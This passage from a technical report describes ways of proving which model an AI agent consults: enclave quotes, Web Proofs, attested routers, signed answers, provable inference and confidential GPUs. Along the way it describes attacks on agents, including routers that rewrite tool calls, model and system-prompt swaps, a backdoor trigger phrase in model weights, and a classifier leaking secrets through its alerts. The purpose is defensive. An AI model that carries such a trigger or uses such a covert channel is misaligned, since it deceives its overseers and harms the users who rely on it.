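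Asking one model repeatedly does not replace asking several. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Ding found that when GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. If all the answers come from one provider, their agreement also offers no protection against tampering.

Shared errors do not help a dishonest provider much, since it cannot choose which mistakes the other models make. They are more useful to an outsider who can write to the agent. A fake invoice that fools one model may well fool the other two, and the wrapper would then pay it with the approval of all three.

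The wrapper also needs a rule for which answers count as the same. This is easy for a choice among ten suppliers but harder for an amount, because one model may request $940 and another $945. The programmer can round amounts or offer the models a few fixed options, which makes agreement more likely but restricts their choices.

Exact comparison doesn't work for free text. Two models asked for a social-media post will almost never write the same one, and Cai and colleagues found that even copies of one model on different services can word their answers differently. The wrapper could use another model to check whether two drafts mean the same thing, but whoever runs that model could approve a draft with a different meaning.

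A more practical design has one model write the post and two others vote on whether to publish it. If the voting models worked as intended, a dishonest provider of the writing model could no longer publish an obvious scam through the agent. The provider could still publish any post the voting models would accept, and for an agent that comments on the news, that includes many misleading posts.

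## Proving that an answer arrived unchanged from a named server

An authenticated response is an answer with proof that it came unchanged from a named server. The proof covers a single answer, such as the one that led the treasury agent to make a payment, whereas statistical tests assess an endpoint over many requests.

Several methods establish, with modest overhead, that a particular server sent the bytes of an answer. They don't establish that the named model computed those bytes, because the server's owner controls what it sends.

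### What the agent's own enclave can prove

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, assures a wrapper that a response came from the server whose certificate it checked. But a saved recording of the connection can't prove this to a counterpart, because the client and server use the same secret keys after the opening handshake. The wrapper, as the client, could have written the response itself and encrypted it exactly as the server would have.

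An enclave can avoid this problem. The wrapper keeps the connection's keys inside the enclave, checks the server's certificate, and puts a hash of the server's name, the prompt and the answer into the application-supplied field of a fresh quote. A counterpart who has read the code can use the quote to confirm that the answer arrived over a connection to that server. An attested agent that connects directly to its provider can therefore prove the first claim with hardware it already has.

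This isn't enough for every agent, because some run on ordinary machines and some counterparts may want evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's enclave. If the agent uses a router, the encrypted connection ends at the router, so a proof about that connection shows only what the router sent.

### Web Proofs

A Web Proof is a signed record of an encrypted connection, made with the help of an independent service called a notary. Grigor and colleagues use Web Proofs in VET to authenticate agents whose host may be dishonest. The procedure goes like this:

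1. The host's program and the notary jointly open a TLS connection to the model provider. Neither can complete the connection without the other, so the host can't forge the server's messages.
2. The two run the connection through multi-party computation, a technique for calculating a joint result without revealing each side's inputs. Only the host's program learns the text of the request and the response.
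3. The notary signs a short cryptographic commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The host shows the counterpart the parts of the exchange that matter and hides others, such as the API key.
5. The counterpart checks the notary's signature and the server's identity. They then check that the request and response fit the agent's published identity document, which contains hashes of the code that builds requests and reads answers.

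The provider sees an ordinary customer and doesn't have to change anything. The notary learns neither the text nor which server the host contacted.

The counterpart should check carefully which parts of the exchange the host has hidden. The agent's hidden standing instructions might include a line favouring one supplier, and the proof would still be valid because the provider did send that answer in response to that request.

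A host and a notary working together could forge an exchange, and so could anyone who stole the notary's signing key. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's role among several organisations or running the notary in an enclave. In their tests, the enclave raised the total time for a 32-message conversation from 136 to 152 seconds.

The scheme also can't show that a proof is recent or that it is the only one. A host could ask the model the same question twenty times and present its favorite answer. Timestamps would help against old proofs, and an attested wrapper with a fixed retry limit would help against repeated questions, so an agent might reasonably use both an enclave and Web Proofs.

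### How much time notarisation takes

Grigor and colleagues timed direct calls, calls through an enclave proxy (an attested program that relays the traffic), and calls with Web Proofs. Each new message had a 500-byte request and a 1 KB response.

| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Web Proof, 1st message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
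| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The proxies added at most about 20% to the time a call took. Web Proofs made the first message take roughly 15% to 80% longer, and by the 32nd message a call took about two to eight times as long as a direct one.

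The extra time hardly depends on the model. At the 32nd message it was between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds for all five models, so the ratios look worst for the fastest ones. The delay grows with the length of the conversation, because each request repeats the earlier messages and the notary has to process them again. An agent that regularly summarises its history would keep the delay closer to that of the first message.

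Long prompts may be a bigger obstacle than the delay. The public notary in these tests accepted at most 4 KB of outgoing data per session, and the researchers' own notaries accepted 64 KB. In English, 64 KB is perhaps 16,000 tokens, and the prompt of an agent with a long memory and many tools can easily exceed that.

The GPT-4o figures also illustrate the problem with routers. Grigor and colleagues reached that model through a gateway called RedPill, so a Web Proof of the call would show only that RedPill sent the answer, not that it came from OpenAI.

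They also built VeriTrade, a trading agent that fetches prices and prediction-market data, asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to do, and trades on a decentralised exchange. An authenticated decision took 4.20 seconds on average with an enclave proxy and 5.80 seconds with Web Proofs. They still chose Web Proofs for the calls to Claude, because a proxy handles the API key and the trading instructions in plain text, and a flaw in its enclave could expose them. The market data is public, so it goes through the proxy. This division seems sensible for an agent that trades occasionally, since an extra 1.6 seconds will rarely matter.

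### Routers that run in an enclave

An enclave proxy can also replace an untrusted router. In June 2026, Xie and colleagues presented AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read or change the traffic. The operator handles billing, customer accounts and the choice of provider account on an ordinary machine. Only the code that processes prompts and answers runs in the enclave.

1. The operator publishes the source code and records a signed description of the build in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite. The client reads the code, rebuilds it, and notes the measurement it should have.
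2. At the start of a session, a small program on the client's side, the sidecar, sends the enclave a random number. The enclave returns a quote containing the measurement, that number and a hash of the certificate for the current connection.
3. The sidecar checks all three and releases the prompt only if they are correct.
4. The operator's machine tells the enclave which provider and account to use, but only by name. The enclave looks up the address in a list that is part of its measured code.
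5. The enclave forwards the prompt unchanged, relays the answer byte for byte as it arrives, and reports only usage figures such as token counts to the operator.

The order of the third step matters for privacy because other attested gateways let the client check only after it has sent the prompt, when a failed check can no longer keep the prompt secret. Xie and colleagues also point out that an agent may act on the first part of an answer before the rest arrives. A signature at the end of the answer would come too late to stop it, whereas AEGIS protects every piece in transit.

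The researchers tried four kinds of attack: rewriting tool calls, replacing software packages with malicious ones, attacking only after a trigger, and copying credentials. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, of which 3.7 came from simply relaying the traffic and 2.0 from the enclave and its checks. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4 MB request, and opening a session added another 12 milliseconds. Calls to real providers through AEGIS took about a second, so most users would not notice the added delay.

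These guarantees depend on somebody reading the relay's code, so the researchers kept it to 851 lines. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the nearest open-source alternative. To test whether coding agents could audit the code, the researchers planted ten faults in a small version of the program. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. This is encouraging, but a dishonest operator would try to hide a fault more carefully than the researchers did, and they don't treat the result as proof that an audit would find every fault.

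The operator can still drop requests and choose among the approved providers. It can also see the size and timing of each encrypted piece, from which an attacker can sometimes reconstruct parts of a streamed answer. A dishonest certificate authority could help someone impersonate the provider, because AEGIS accepts any valid certificate for the provider's address. Pinning the provider's own key would prevent this, but requests would then fail at every routine key change until the operator published a new build with a new measurement.

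An agent in an enclave can include the sidecar in its measured code. A counterpart who reads that code then knows that the wrapper never sends a prompt to an unverified router. Otherwise, the counterpart would have little evidence of this, because AEGIS protects the live connection but doesn't issue receipts that others can check later.

Xie and colleagues tested AEGIS with OpenAI, Google's Gemini and OpenRouter. OpenRouter is itself a router, so AEGIS can show that an answer arrived unchanged from OpenRouter but not what happened to it before that. The design could extend to a chain of attested routers, each checking the next, but the prototype covers only one.

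### Signatures from the provider

If providers signed their answers, an agent could use any router and still detect tampering. In May 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed a way to sign answers, called sign-c, after their experiments showed how far one altered field can redirect an agent.

A signature over the exact bytes of a response would often fail for innocent reasons, because honest routers change the spacing or the order of fields. sign-c therefore covers only the parts that trigger actions. It reduces the response c to a standard form κ(c), which contains the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the reason the model stopped. The signed data is:

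b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here, s identifies the session, t is the number of the turn, q is the request and H is a hash function. A small program beside the agent recomputes b from what it sent and received, and lets the wrapper act only if the result matches b and the signature is valid. The check fails if a router changes the amount of a payment, because κ(c) changes, or if it replays an old answer, because t is wrong.

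A router could also remove the signature and make it look as if the provider never signs. The agent's side therefore needs to have the provider's key in advance, along with the information that answers should be signed. It can get both directly from the provider's website or with the software at installation. For an agent in an enclave, the deployer can write the key into the measured code, where counterparts can check it.

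The whole scheme added a median of 2.97 milliseconds. Luo and colleagues give this as 0.0167% of the time the model took, but their median model call lasted almost 18 seconds. For a one-second call, the same delay would still be only about 0.3%.

In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered response and accepted all 694 genuine ones. No provider took part. The researchers ran the signing program themselves on a popular open-source router and tested it with reordered fields and changed spacing. They did not test answers that a router had reassembled from a stream or translated from one provider's format to another's, though false alarms seem more likely in those cases.

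sign-c doesn't cover ordinary text. This hardly matters for the treasury, whose payments are tool calls. It matters a great deal for an agent whose wrapper publishes the model's text as a post, because a router could rewrite the whole post without affecting the signature. The deployer could fix this by having the model submit each post as an argument of a tool call.

The standard form doesn't include the model's name either. Luo and colleagues expect a change of model to show up as a signature under the wrong key. That works if every model has its own key, but if a provider used one key for all its models, a router could request the cheapest one and return a properly signed answer.

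*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a scheme that signs the complete answer, including its text. The scheme puts the data into a standard format before hashing, so spacing and field order don't affect the hash. If a trusted router edits an answer for a legitimate reason, such as removing personal details, it adds a signed receipt that links the original to the edited version.

For an answer that arrives in pieces, AEX builds a chain of hashes, much as Dstack does with its register:

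chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ + Hᵢ)

Hᵢ is the hash of piece i together with its number, and the chain starts from a hash of the request. Removing, changing or reordering a piece changes every later value in the chain. The provider can sign the chain at checkpoints, so a wrapper could verify an early tool call before acting on it. This would answer Xie and colleagues' objection to signatures that arrive only at the end, at least when no router has altered the stream.

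### Which providers sign their answers

As of late 2026, no major provider appears to sign its API's answers. Luo and colleagues wrote in May that providers attach no verifiable integrity tags. In August, Flores (2026) proposed an internet standard for signing API answers in *The AIDP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, a one-person submission. Flores argued that a response carries "no verifiable statement of what produced it".

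At least one small provider, EigenLabs, does sign its responses. According to its *Verify Signature* page, every response from its EigenAI service comes with a signature over a network number, the model's name, the prompt and the output. A valid signature shows that EigenLabs has vouched for the model's name, but the company could sign that name next to any text. The signature therefore doesn't prove that the specific model is authentic, as the documentation says it does.

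EigenLabs also joins the four items without separators, which creates a smaller problem. Suppose a prompt ends with "Your advice:" and the model answers " do not pay supplier A". Someone could move " do not" to the end of the prompt and present " pay supplier A" as the answer. The joined text would be identical, so the signature would still be valid. A counterpart would need another way to learn where the prompt ended.

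Signing takes a provider little computing time, so the obstacles are probably commercial and organisational. In *Feature request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer asks for a way to prove to strangers that a text came from the company's API. Only the customer's own project can look up a response's ID, so strangers can't check it, and anyone can fake a screenshot. Another user replies that OpenAI's models run on thousands of servers, some belonging to other companies, and that a signing key on each would be hard to keep secret. The user adds that OpenAI would need a business reason to do this.

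The customer suggests a separate, well-guarded service that signs answers after the model has produced them. That would protect the key, but all the service's information would come from the model's server, so if the server reported the wrong model, the service would sign the wrong name.

### What an honest provider still has to supply

The following table assumes that the hardware and the cryptography work as intended.

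| Method | Who can no longer alter the answer | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Quote from the agent's enclave, with a direct connection | The agent's host | The provider |
| Web Proof, with a direct connection | The agent's host | The provider, or the host and notary together |
| AEGIS | The operator of that router | The provider, and any router further along |
| sign-c | Any router, for tool calls | The provider, and any router for ordinary text |

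The provider appears in every row. Xie and colleagues assume that both the provider and the model are honest, and VET and sign-c also leave a dishonest provider out of scope. Guan states that an AEX signature doesn't prove which weights the provider used or whether it added a hidden prompt.

In both the Gemini version switch and Anthropic's server faults of 2025, a Web Proof or a signature would have confirmed only that the answers came from the right company.

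Authenticated responses are still useful to a counterpart who trusts a large provider but not an unknown reseller. The counterpart can rely on the provider's reputation because no intermediary can forge or alter its responses undetected. A signature that covers the model's name would also give customers evidence against a provider that substituted a cheaper model. If a court or a former employee later revealed the substitution, the provider could not disown its signed statements. This would deter routine substitution more than it would deter altering a single answer, which might never come to light.

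### Proving which model computed the answer

Zero-knowledge proofs can support the second claim without revealing the model's weights. The provider first commits to the weights, as in the auditing scheme by Guo and colleagues, but then attaches a proof to every answer rather than only a sample. Someone who altered an answer on the provider's own server could not produce a valid proof for the altered version.

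The difficulty is the amount of computation, because a large language model performs billions of operations for every token and the proof has to account for all of them. In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues estimated that such proofs multiplied the computation needed by 100 to 10,000, and that the best systems could handle only models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model.

The size limit has since risen a lot. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published with researchers from several other institutions, presents a system called FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

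Generating proofs took about 72 times as much GPU capacity as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. One H100, a data-centre graphics processor, handled about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens used about nine seconds of its time. At the same rate, an agent that sent 16,000 tokens of history with each call would need almost two and a half minutes of GPU time per call. The proof for the 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB, and checking it took about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads.

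This is far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it could suit an agent that makes a few important decisions. If an ordinary call cost the treasury agent one cent and the price rose in proportion to the computation, proofs for its 24 daily payments would cost around $20 a day. The wrapper could wait for the proof, check it, and only then send the money.

Even with the proof, customers of a closed model would have to take the provider's word that the weights identified by the commitment belong to the model it advertises. A provider that could choose the random seed could also rerun the right model with different seeds until it liked the answer.

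The software could also contain mistakes. The FlashProve team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer. According to Pogorelec, this proof doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. FlashProve is a prototype, and an agent can use its kind of proof only if the agent's provider agrees to generate it.

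## Confidential GPU inference: attesting the machine that runs the model

A provider can also run the model in an enclave, so that the hardware attests to the software that computes each answer. FlashProve's proofs don't depend on trusted hardware, but they take many times the computing power of running the model. Confidential GPU inference runs the model almost as usual, but the counterpart has to trust the GPU maker as well as the CPU maker they already trust when they accept the agent's quote.

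### Bringing the GPU into the enclave

Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips with their own memory. An enclave that covered only the CPU would have to send prompts and weights unencrypted to a GPU that the host controls. Computing directly on encrypted data would avoid this but is still far too slow. *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that produces about one token every five seconds.

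Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode for this purpose. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how it works on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200:

1. The CPU starts a confidential virtual machine, an enclave that holds a whole operating system, and measures what it loads.
2. A program in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number. The GPU returns a signed report on its own state that includes the number. It created the signing key while starting up, and an identity key built into the chip vouches for that key.
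3. The program follows the certificates back to NVIDIA and asks an NVIDIA service whether it has revoked any of them.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference values for that driver and firmware and compares them with the report. If a value doesn't match, the GPU fails.
5. The CPU and GPU agree on a shared key through SPDM, a standard protocol that devices use to authenticate each other.
6. The virtual machine encrypts whatever it sends to the GPU and places it in a bounce buffer, a stretch of ordinary memory that the host can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it in its own protected memory. Results return the same way.

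The encryption also exposes tampering, so the host can delay or drop the data but can't change a prompt or an answer on the way.

The GPU's report covers its firmware, driver and security settings, such as whether debugging is off. It contains nothing about the model, so a GPU could produce the same report whether it was running a leading model or a random text generator. Evidence about the model has to come from the software in the virtual machine.

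The Hopper scheme that Schambach and colleagues describe encrypts the link between CPU and GPU, and they tested it with one H200. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the HGX B200 and B300 systems from the next generation, Blackwell, can join up to eight GPUs in confidential mode and also encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between them.

This matters because large models don't fit on one GPU. NVIDIA tested its B300 system with a Qwen model that has 397 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. Those weights would fill almost all the memory of five 80 GB H100s. GPUs that run a model together send each other intermediate results, and anyone who could alter those results could alter the answer. Blackwell is therefore the more useful generation for an agent that needs a very large model. In NVIDIA's own test, the confidential mode slowed the system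 by less than 10%.

### One check for the agent and its model

The agent and its model now each have an enclave, and the counterpart needs to know that the first really consults the second. The model server can provide the link with a quote over three values:

q = Sign(m, h, k)

Here m is the measurement of the server's software, h is a hash of the weights, and k is the public key for the encrypted connection, which the server generated inside its enclave. The deployer writes the expected values of m and h into the wrapper. Before sending a prompt, the wrapper requests q, checks the signature, compares m and h with the expected values, and encrypts the prompt with k. If any check fails, it sends nothing.

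The expected values are part of the wrapper's code, so the agent's measurement covers them. A counterpart who has read that code only has to check the agent's quote and never needs to contact the model server.

In the earlier formula r = f(x, s, a₁, …, aₙ), the answers a₁ to aₙ came from an unknown source. They now have a known one:

aᵢ = M(pᵢ, uᵢ)

M is the model whose weights have the hash h, pᵢ is the prompt, and uᵢ is the random numbers that the server draws inside its enclave. The provider therefore can't pick a seed that gives the answer it wants. The operator of an attested server sees only encrypted answers. It can drop an answer and wait for the wrapper to try again, but it can't easily tell which supplier the answer names, although the length might be a clue. If the server code gives the provider no other access, the provider can't choose an action from the agent's reachable set.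 It can still stop serving the agent, as Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges for the company's own service.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began offering an encrypted version of its hosting service, Model Vault, in September 2026. It works much like the chain above. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a small client program run by the customer requests evidence about the CPU and the GPU, compares the measurements with a published policy, and checks that the evidence includes the connection key. If any check fails, the program refuses the connection. Every answer also comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check before relying on the answer. An agent could include the client program in its measured image.

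The documentation describes the server code as open source and reproducible, but Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere still planned to publish the full serving stack at the time of the launch. A deployer would want to rebuild the code and compare the measurements before relying on either description.

### What breaks the chain

The weights are the easiest part to leave out of an attestation. A model server is usually a general program that loads whatever weights it receives, so its measurement stays the same when the model changes. Cohere's list of measured items includes the firmware, the kernel, the inference software and the rules on what may run, but doesn't mention the weights. A quote over those items would show that a known program was running, but not which model it had loaded.

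On 5 May 2026, a request to NEAR AI's attested service for DeepSeek-V3.1 went to a Qwen model instead, according to *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that tests such services daily. The client detected the substitution by comparing the model name in the attested information with the name it had requested. A hash of the weights would be stronger evidence than a name. According to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), the provider Tinfoil has a tool called Modelwrap that ties the enclave's measurement to a commitment to the model's weights.

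A system prompt that the operator can change remotely is just as damaging. If the server reads standing instructions from a settings file outside the measurement, the operator could add "prefer supplier A" to that file, and the quote would still be valid because the weights and software would be the right ones. The same goes for any other unmeasured input that affects the answer. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them severe, in WhatsApp's private AI service, which uses AMD enclaves and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. The first lesson in its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) is never to trust data outside the measurement.

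Administrators may also have access to the machine. Many cloud services manage their machines with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine without changing the measurement taken at start-up. In their design, a second check measures the application itself, and the application receives its keys only if it passes. Their design also prevents the operating system from copying out the application's memory.

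Updates are a harder problem because the server needs them. Cohere's client installs a new policy if it has the right signature and appears in a public log. This keeps customers connected when the server software changes, but it also lets whoever controls the release process approve different software without any change to the agent's code. A deployer can pin the exact measurement instead, but the agent will then lose access to its model at the next update. For an agent that nobody can modify, a reasonable compromise might be to accept a signed update only after it has been public for some weeks, if the old version keeps running until then.

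An update route can also be left open by accident. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes an attack on NEAR AI between 6 and 8 November that year. The company served its models with SGLang, an open-source program that has a command for replacing the weights while the server runs. The command can also run code contained in the data it receives, so it is meant to be protected by an administrator's password, which NEAR AI had never set. The attacker got through a flaw in the company's own proxy, reached one of the administrative commands and ran malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had noted the missing password in August.

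All the software in that enclave could have matched its measurement when the machine loaded it, and a fresh quote won't necessarily reveal what an intruder has done since. If a server needs to change weights while running, its code should record the hash of the new weights in the attested information before answering again.

The encryption key for the answer also needs protection. Miller reports that Venice, which resells access to models, used a request format that put this key outside the encrypted part, and that Venice's server rewrote that field every time. An insider could have substituted a different key and read the answers. The insider could presumably also have changed the answers before passing them on, unless the model server signed them. Four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw since March.

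### Swapping the model in an experiment

If nothing checks which model an agent uses, a switch to a new one may go unnoticed. Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested this in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, using simulated organisations whose agents handled student records and passed requests to each other.

The researchers replaced agents' approved models with GPT-3.5-Turbo in 75 trials, covering five approved models, five wordings of the request and three attempts at each combination. A panel of five AI models read the record of each trial and voted on whether anything had stopped the attack. Nothing stopped it in any trial, because the substitute did the work it was given. When the system compared the running model with the approved one before each agent started, it stopped the attack every time.

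The researchers also replaced the system prompt. The agents stopped 27% of these attacks by refusing the new instructions, while comparing the prompt's hash with the approved one stopped all of them. Swapping an approved tool for a tampered version succeeded in about a fifth of trials until the researchers added the equivalent check for tools.

The perfect scores follow from the design, because the comparison ran in the same program as the agents, with no enclave and nobody falsifying the result. The released version relies on a report from the machine that runs the agent, and the researchers state that it can't detect a false report from a compromised machine. Some of the approved models, such as GPT-4o-mini, are closed, so the check must have compared the agent's settings rather than the weights at OpenAI. A router that accepted a request for GPT-4o-mini and answered with a different model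 would have passed.

Without attestation, neither the agent nor its partners have much reason to suspect that the model has been swapped, because the replacement can still complete its tasks. An attested model server could supply a trustworthy report of which model is running, which this system lacks.

### A plain API, an attested gateway and an attested server

Sellers use words such as "private", "verified" and "attested" for quite different services. The table assumes that the hardware works and each enclave runs sound code.

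| | Plain API | Attested gateway to a closed model | Attested server with measured weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a quote covers | There is no quote | The program that forwards prompts | The program that runs the model, and the weights |
| Who can read the prompt | The provider | The provider | Nobody outside the enclave |
| Who can choose the answer | The provider | The provider | Nobody |
| Who can withhold the answer | The provider | The gateway's operator or the provider | The server's operator |

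AEGIS, the attested router described earlier, belongs in the middle column.

Phala's catalogue shows how easily a buyer could confuse the last two columns. *Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7* labels a closed Anthropic model "attestation" and "Intel TDX", and names Anthropic as the provider. The listing for the older Claude Opus 4.5 calls the attestation a "gateway report", but also marks the session as "attested upstream". Anthropic doesn't publish its weights, so Phala's enclave most likely forwards the prompts to a service that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners runs. The enclave's quote would then cover only the forwarding.

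A buyer can look for a GPU report in the evidence. Evidence that covers only a CPU almost certainly doesn't come from the machine that runs a large model, and may come from a gateway, which doesn't need a GPU. A GPU report isn't enough, because a machine with a genuine GPU can still forward its prompts elsewhere. The buyer also needs the hash of the weights, and server code that doesn't forward prompts.

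A gateway can be part of a sound chain if it checks the next machine as strictly as the wrapper checks the gateway. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes Venice's attempt at this. The user's software encrypts the prompt for a gateway in an enclave, and the gateway checks the next machine's attestation before connecting to it. The user never sees the later attestation quotes but can read the code that checks them.

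Bednar's audit confirmed the chain as far as the second machine and found several gaps. On Venice's route, the gateway recorded the result of its check but continued even when the check failed. The operator might have been able to install a key for remote access, and the evidence didn't show whether it had. The measured claims didn't cover the model-serving software or the weights. Bednar still thinks such a service gives much better evidence than a promise not to keep logs. That is fair for privacy, but an unmeasured model is a serious gap when the question is who controls the agent.

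Venice's encrypted route also couldn't carry structured tool calls, so the client had to guess them from the model's ordinary text. Bednar found that a coding agent worked this way for a few exchanges and then stopped working. A treasury agent shouldn't send money based on a guess, so it would need a service that supports encrypted, structured tool calls.

### Closed weights

The developer of a closed model wants to keep the weights secret, even from the cloud company that runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design that could satisfy the developer, the cloud company and the customer.

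The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its control, and a separate key service holds the decryption key. The enclave starts a general loader, connects to the key service, and sends a quote that contains a temporary public key. If the measurement in the quote is on the approved list, the key service encrypts the decryption key with that temporary key and returns it, so only the approved loader can read the weights.

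The loader contains no secrets, so the developer can publish its source. The paper recommends letting every party audit the code and reproduce the build, because a party that compiled it alone could add code to copy out prompts or weights. Customers can then verify what happens to their data without seeing the model.

The most convenient place to run the key service is the developer's own cloud account, but a thief who took over an administrator's login there could edit the rules and approve a malicious loader. The paper also considers running the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. For models with dangerous capabilities, developers may want to keep the weights even from their own staff.

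These safeguards mainly protect the weights and the customer's data. The paper treats a customer's ability to verify the program as beneficial but optional, and the general loader is meant to serve many models without changing. An agent's counterpart would therefore also need the loader to hash the weights it has decrypted and include the hash in its quote.

The hash would let outsiders recognise a model without inspecting it. If a tester and an agent both receive quotes with the same hash, they are using the same weights, so the provider can't serve a good model to testers and a cheap one to everyone else. Test results would remain valid as long as the hash stayed the same, and a silent update like the one to Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025 would immediately show up as a changed hash.

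A hash identifies a model's weights but doesn't show how the model will behave. The developer could have trained the model to favour one company's products, and the hash would still correctly identify it. A trained-in trigger would be worse. If the model obeyed any message containing a certain odd phrase, its developer could put the phrase in an ordinary email to the agent and regain much of the control that the enclave had removed. Outside testers would be unlikely to guess the phrase. An independent auditor with access to the weights could look for such behaviour and publish the hash of the version it examined, though no audit could rule out every trigger.

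A proposed open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, would let a customer run closed weights on its own machines instead of the developer's. A file beside the model lists the software allowed to decrypt it. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* explains that the check happens before an agent's first request and has to handle later software updates and expired permissions. The security company OPAQUE created the standard. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

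### Which closed models an agent can call this way

In early December 2026, no closed frontier model appears to be generally available through an attested endpoint. OpenAI has come closest with Private Inference, a service it introduced at its developer conference on 29 September and began testing with a small group of business customers on 25 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and answers stay encrypted while OpenAI's models process them on isolated, attested hardware. The service was still in alpha and had no public price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). An agent could perhaps use it now if its deployer is in the test, but a counterpart would still want to know whether the attestation evidence identifies the model's weights.

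Cohere's encrypted service is on sale, but it offers a limited selection of models. Cohere's own models in its *Supported Models* list are mostly for search, sorting, document reading or speech transcription. Apart from versions customised for a client, the only one that generates text is a small coding model called North Mini Code. The others listed are open-weight models from companies such as Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and each runs on a single H100.

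Some of the largest confidential systems serve their owners' products, so a developer can't connect an outside agent to them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Apple, Google and Meta all have confidential systems in production. Apple's, called Private Cloud Compute, expanded in 2026 to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel TDX and Blackwell GPUs (Lugani and Narjala, 2026, *Verifiable, private AI*). These systems show that the technology works for very large numbers of users.

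Google also rents out confidential machines with GPUs and publishes software that checks a server's attestation before encrypting a prompt for it. A company with closed weights could build an attested endpoint from these parts. The remaining obstacles for the leading developers are probably that they would have to adapt very large serving systems and could no longer see what customers do.

### Filtering for misuse inside the enclave

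A provider that can't read prompts can still check for misuse by running a classifier inside the enclave with the model. The classifier reads the prompt there, where it is already in plain text, blocks the answer if necessary, and sends only an alert outside the enclave.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support safety checks as well as privacy. A provider might receive very little information from such checks. For example, when OpenAI's system scans text that stays with the customer, OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*.

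A measured classifier would also help an agent because the provider couldn't quietly add a rule to refuse that agent without changing the measurement. The parties to an arbitration could test the classifier on sample evidence beforehand and know that the same version would be running when their case came up. If the classifier's rules were public, the parties could also read them, but so could fraudsters looking for gaps. A provider could instead publish only a hash of the classifier, as with closed weights, and let people test it without seeing the rules.

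Even a short alert can carry information out of the enclave. In the auction example, the buyer's limit was $80,000, one of 80 possible values if limits are whole thousands up to that amount. A dishonest classifier could send the limit in binary by raising an alert for each 1 and staying silent for each 0. Seven requests would be enough, because seven signals can distinguish 128 values. The provider would learn the limit even though the enclave worked perfectly. An independent reviewer therefore has to read the classifier's code, and it would be hard to rule out such a leak if the classifier were itself a closed neural network. Combining many customers' alerts into daily totals would reduce the leak, but the provider would find out about fraud later.

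The provider would also lose some of its ability to compare requests across accounts. The enclave could keep a private history and compare them itself, but it would then be storing the sensitive prompts that customers wanted deleted. The provider would also need to change the classifier quickly when new kinds of misuse appear, and each change would give the server a new measurement. An agent that had pinned the old measurement would stop until someone approved the new version.

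## Running an open-weight model inside the agent's own enclave

A deployer can also download an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, and run it in the same enclave as the wrapper. The agent then needs no model provider, and its prompts stay inside the enclave.

In the earlier formula r = f(x, s, a₁, …, aₙ), the answers a₁ to aₙ arrived over the network. If the model is part of the program f, they are no longer inputs, because f computes them:

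r = f(x, s, u)

As before, x and s are the public and secret inputs, and u is the random numbers that the enclave draws. A quote that identifies f covers both the model and the wrapper. Outsiders can still influence the agent through emails, prices and web pages, which reach it as part of x or s.

This works only if the measurement includes the weights, and by default it doesn't.

### Measuring the weights

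The model server reads the weights from disk after the enclave has taken its launch measurement, and the host controls the disk. The deployer could pack the weights into the boot image, but would then need a new image for every change of model. Tinfoil (2026), whose Modelwrap tool came up earlier, describes a method that uses a hash tree instead:

1. The tool splits the weight files into blocks of 4 KB and computes a 32-byte hash of each. It takes 128 of these hashes to fill another 4 KB block.
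2. It hashes the blocks of hashes in the same way, and repeats this until only one hash is left, the root.
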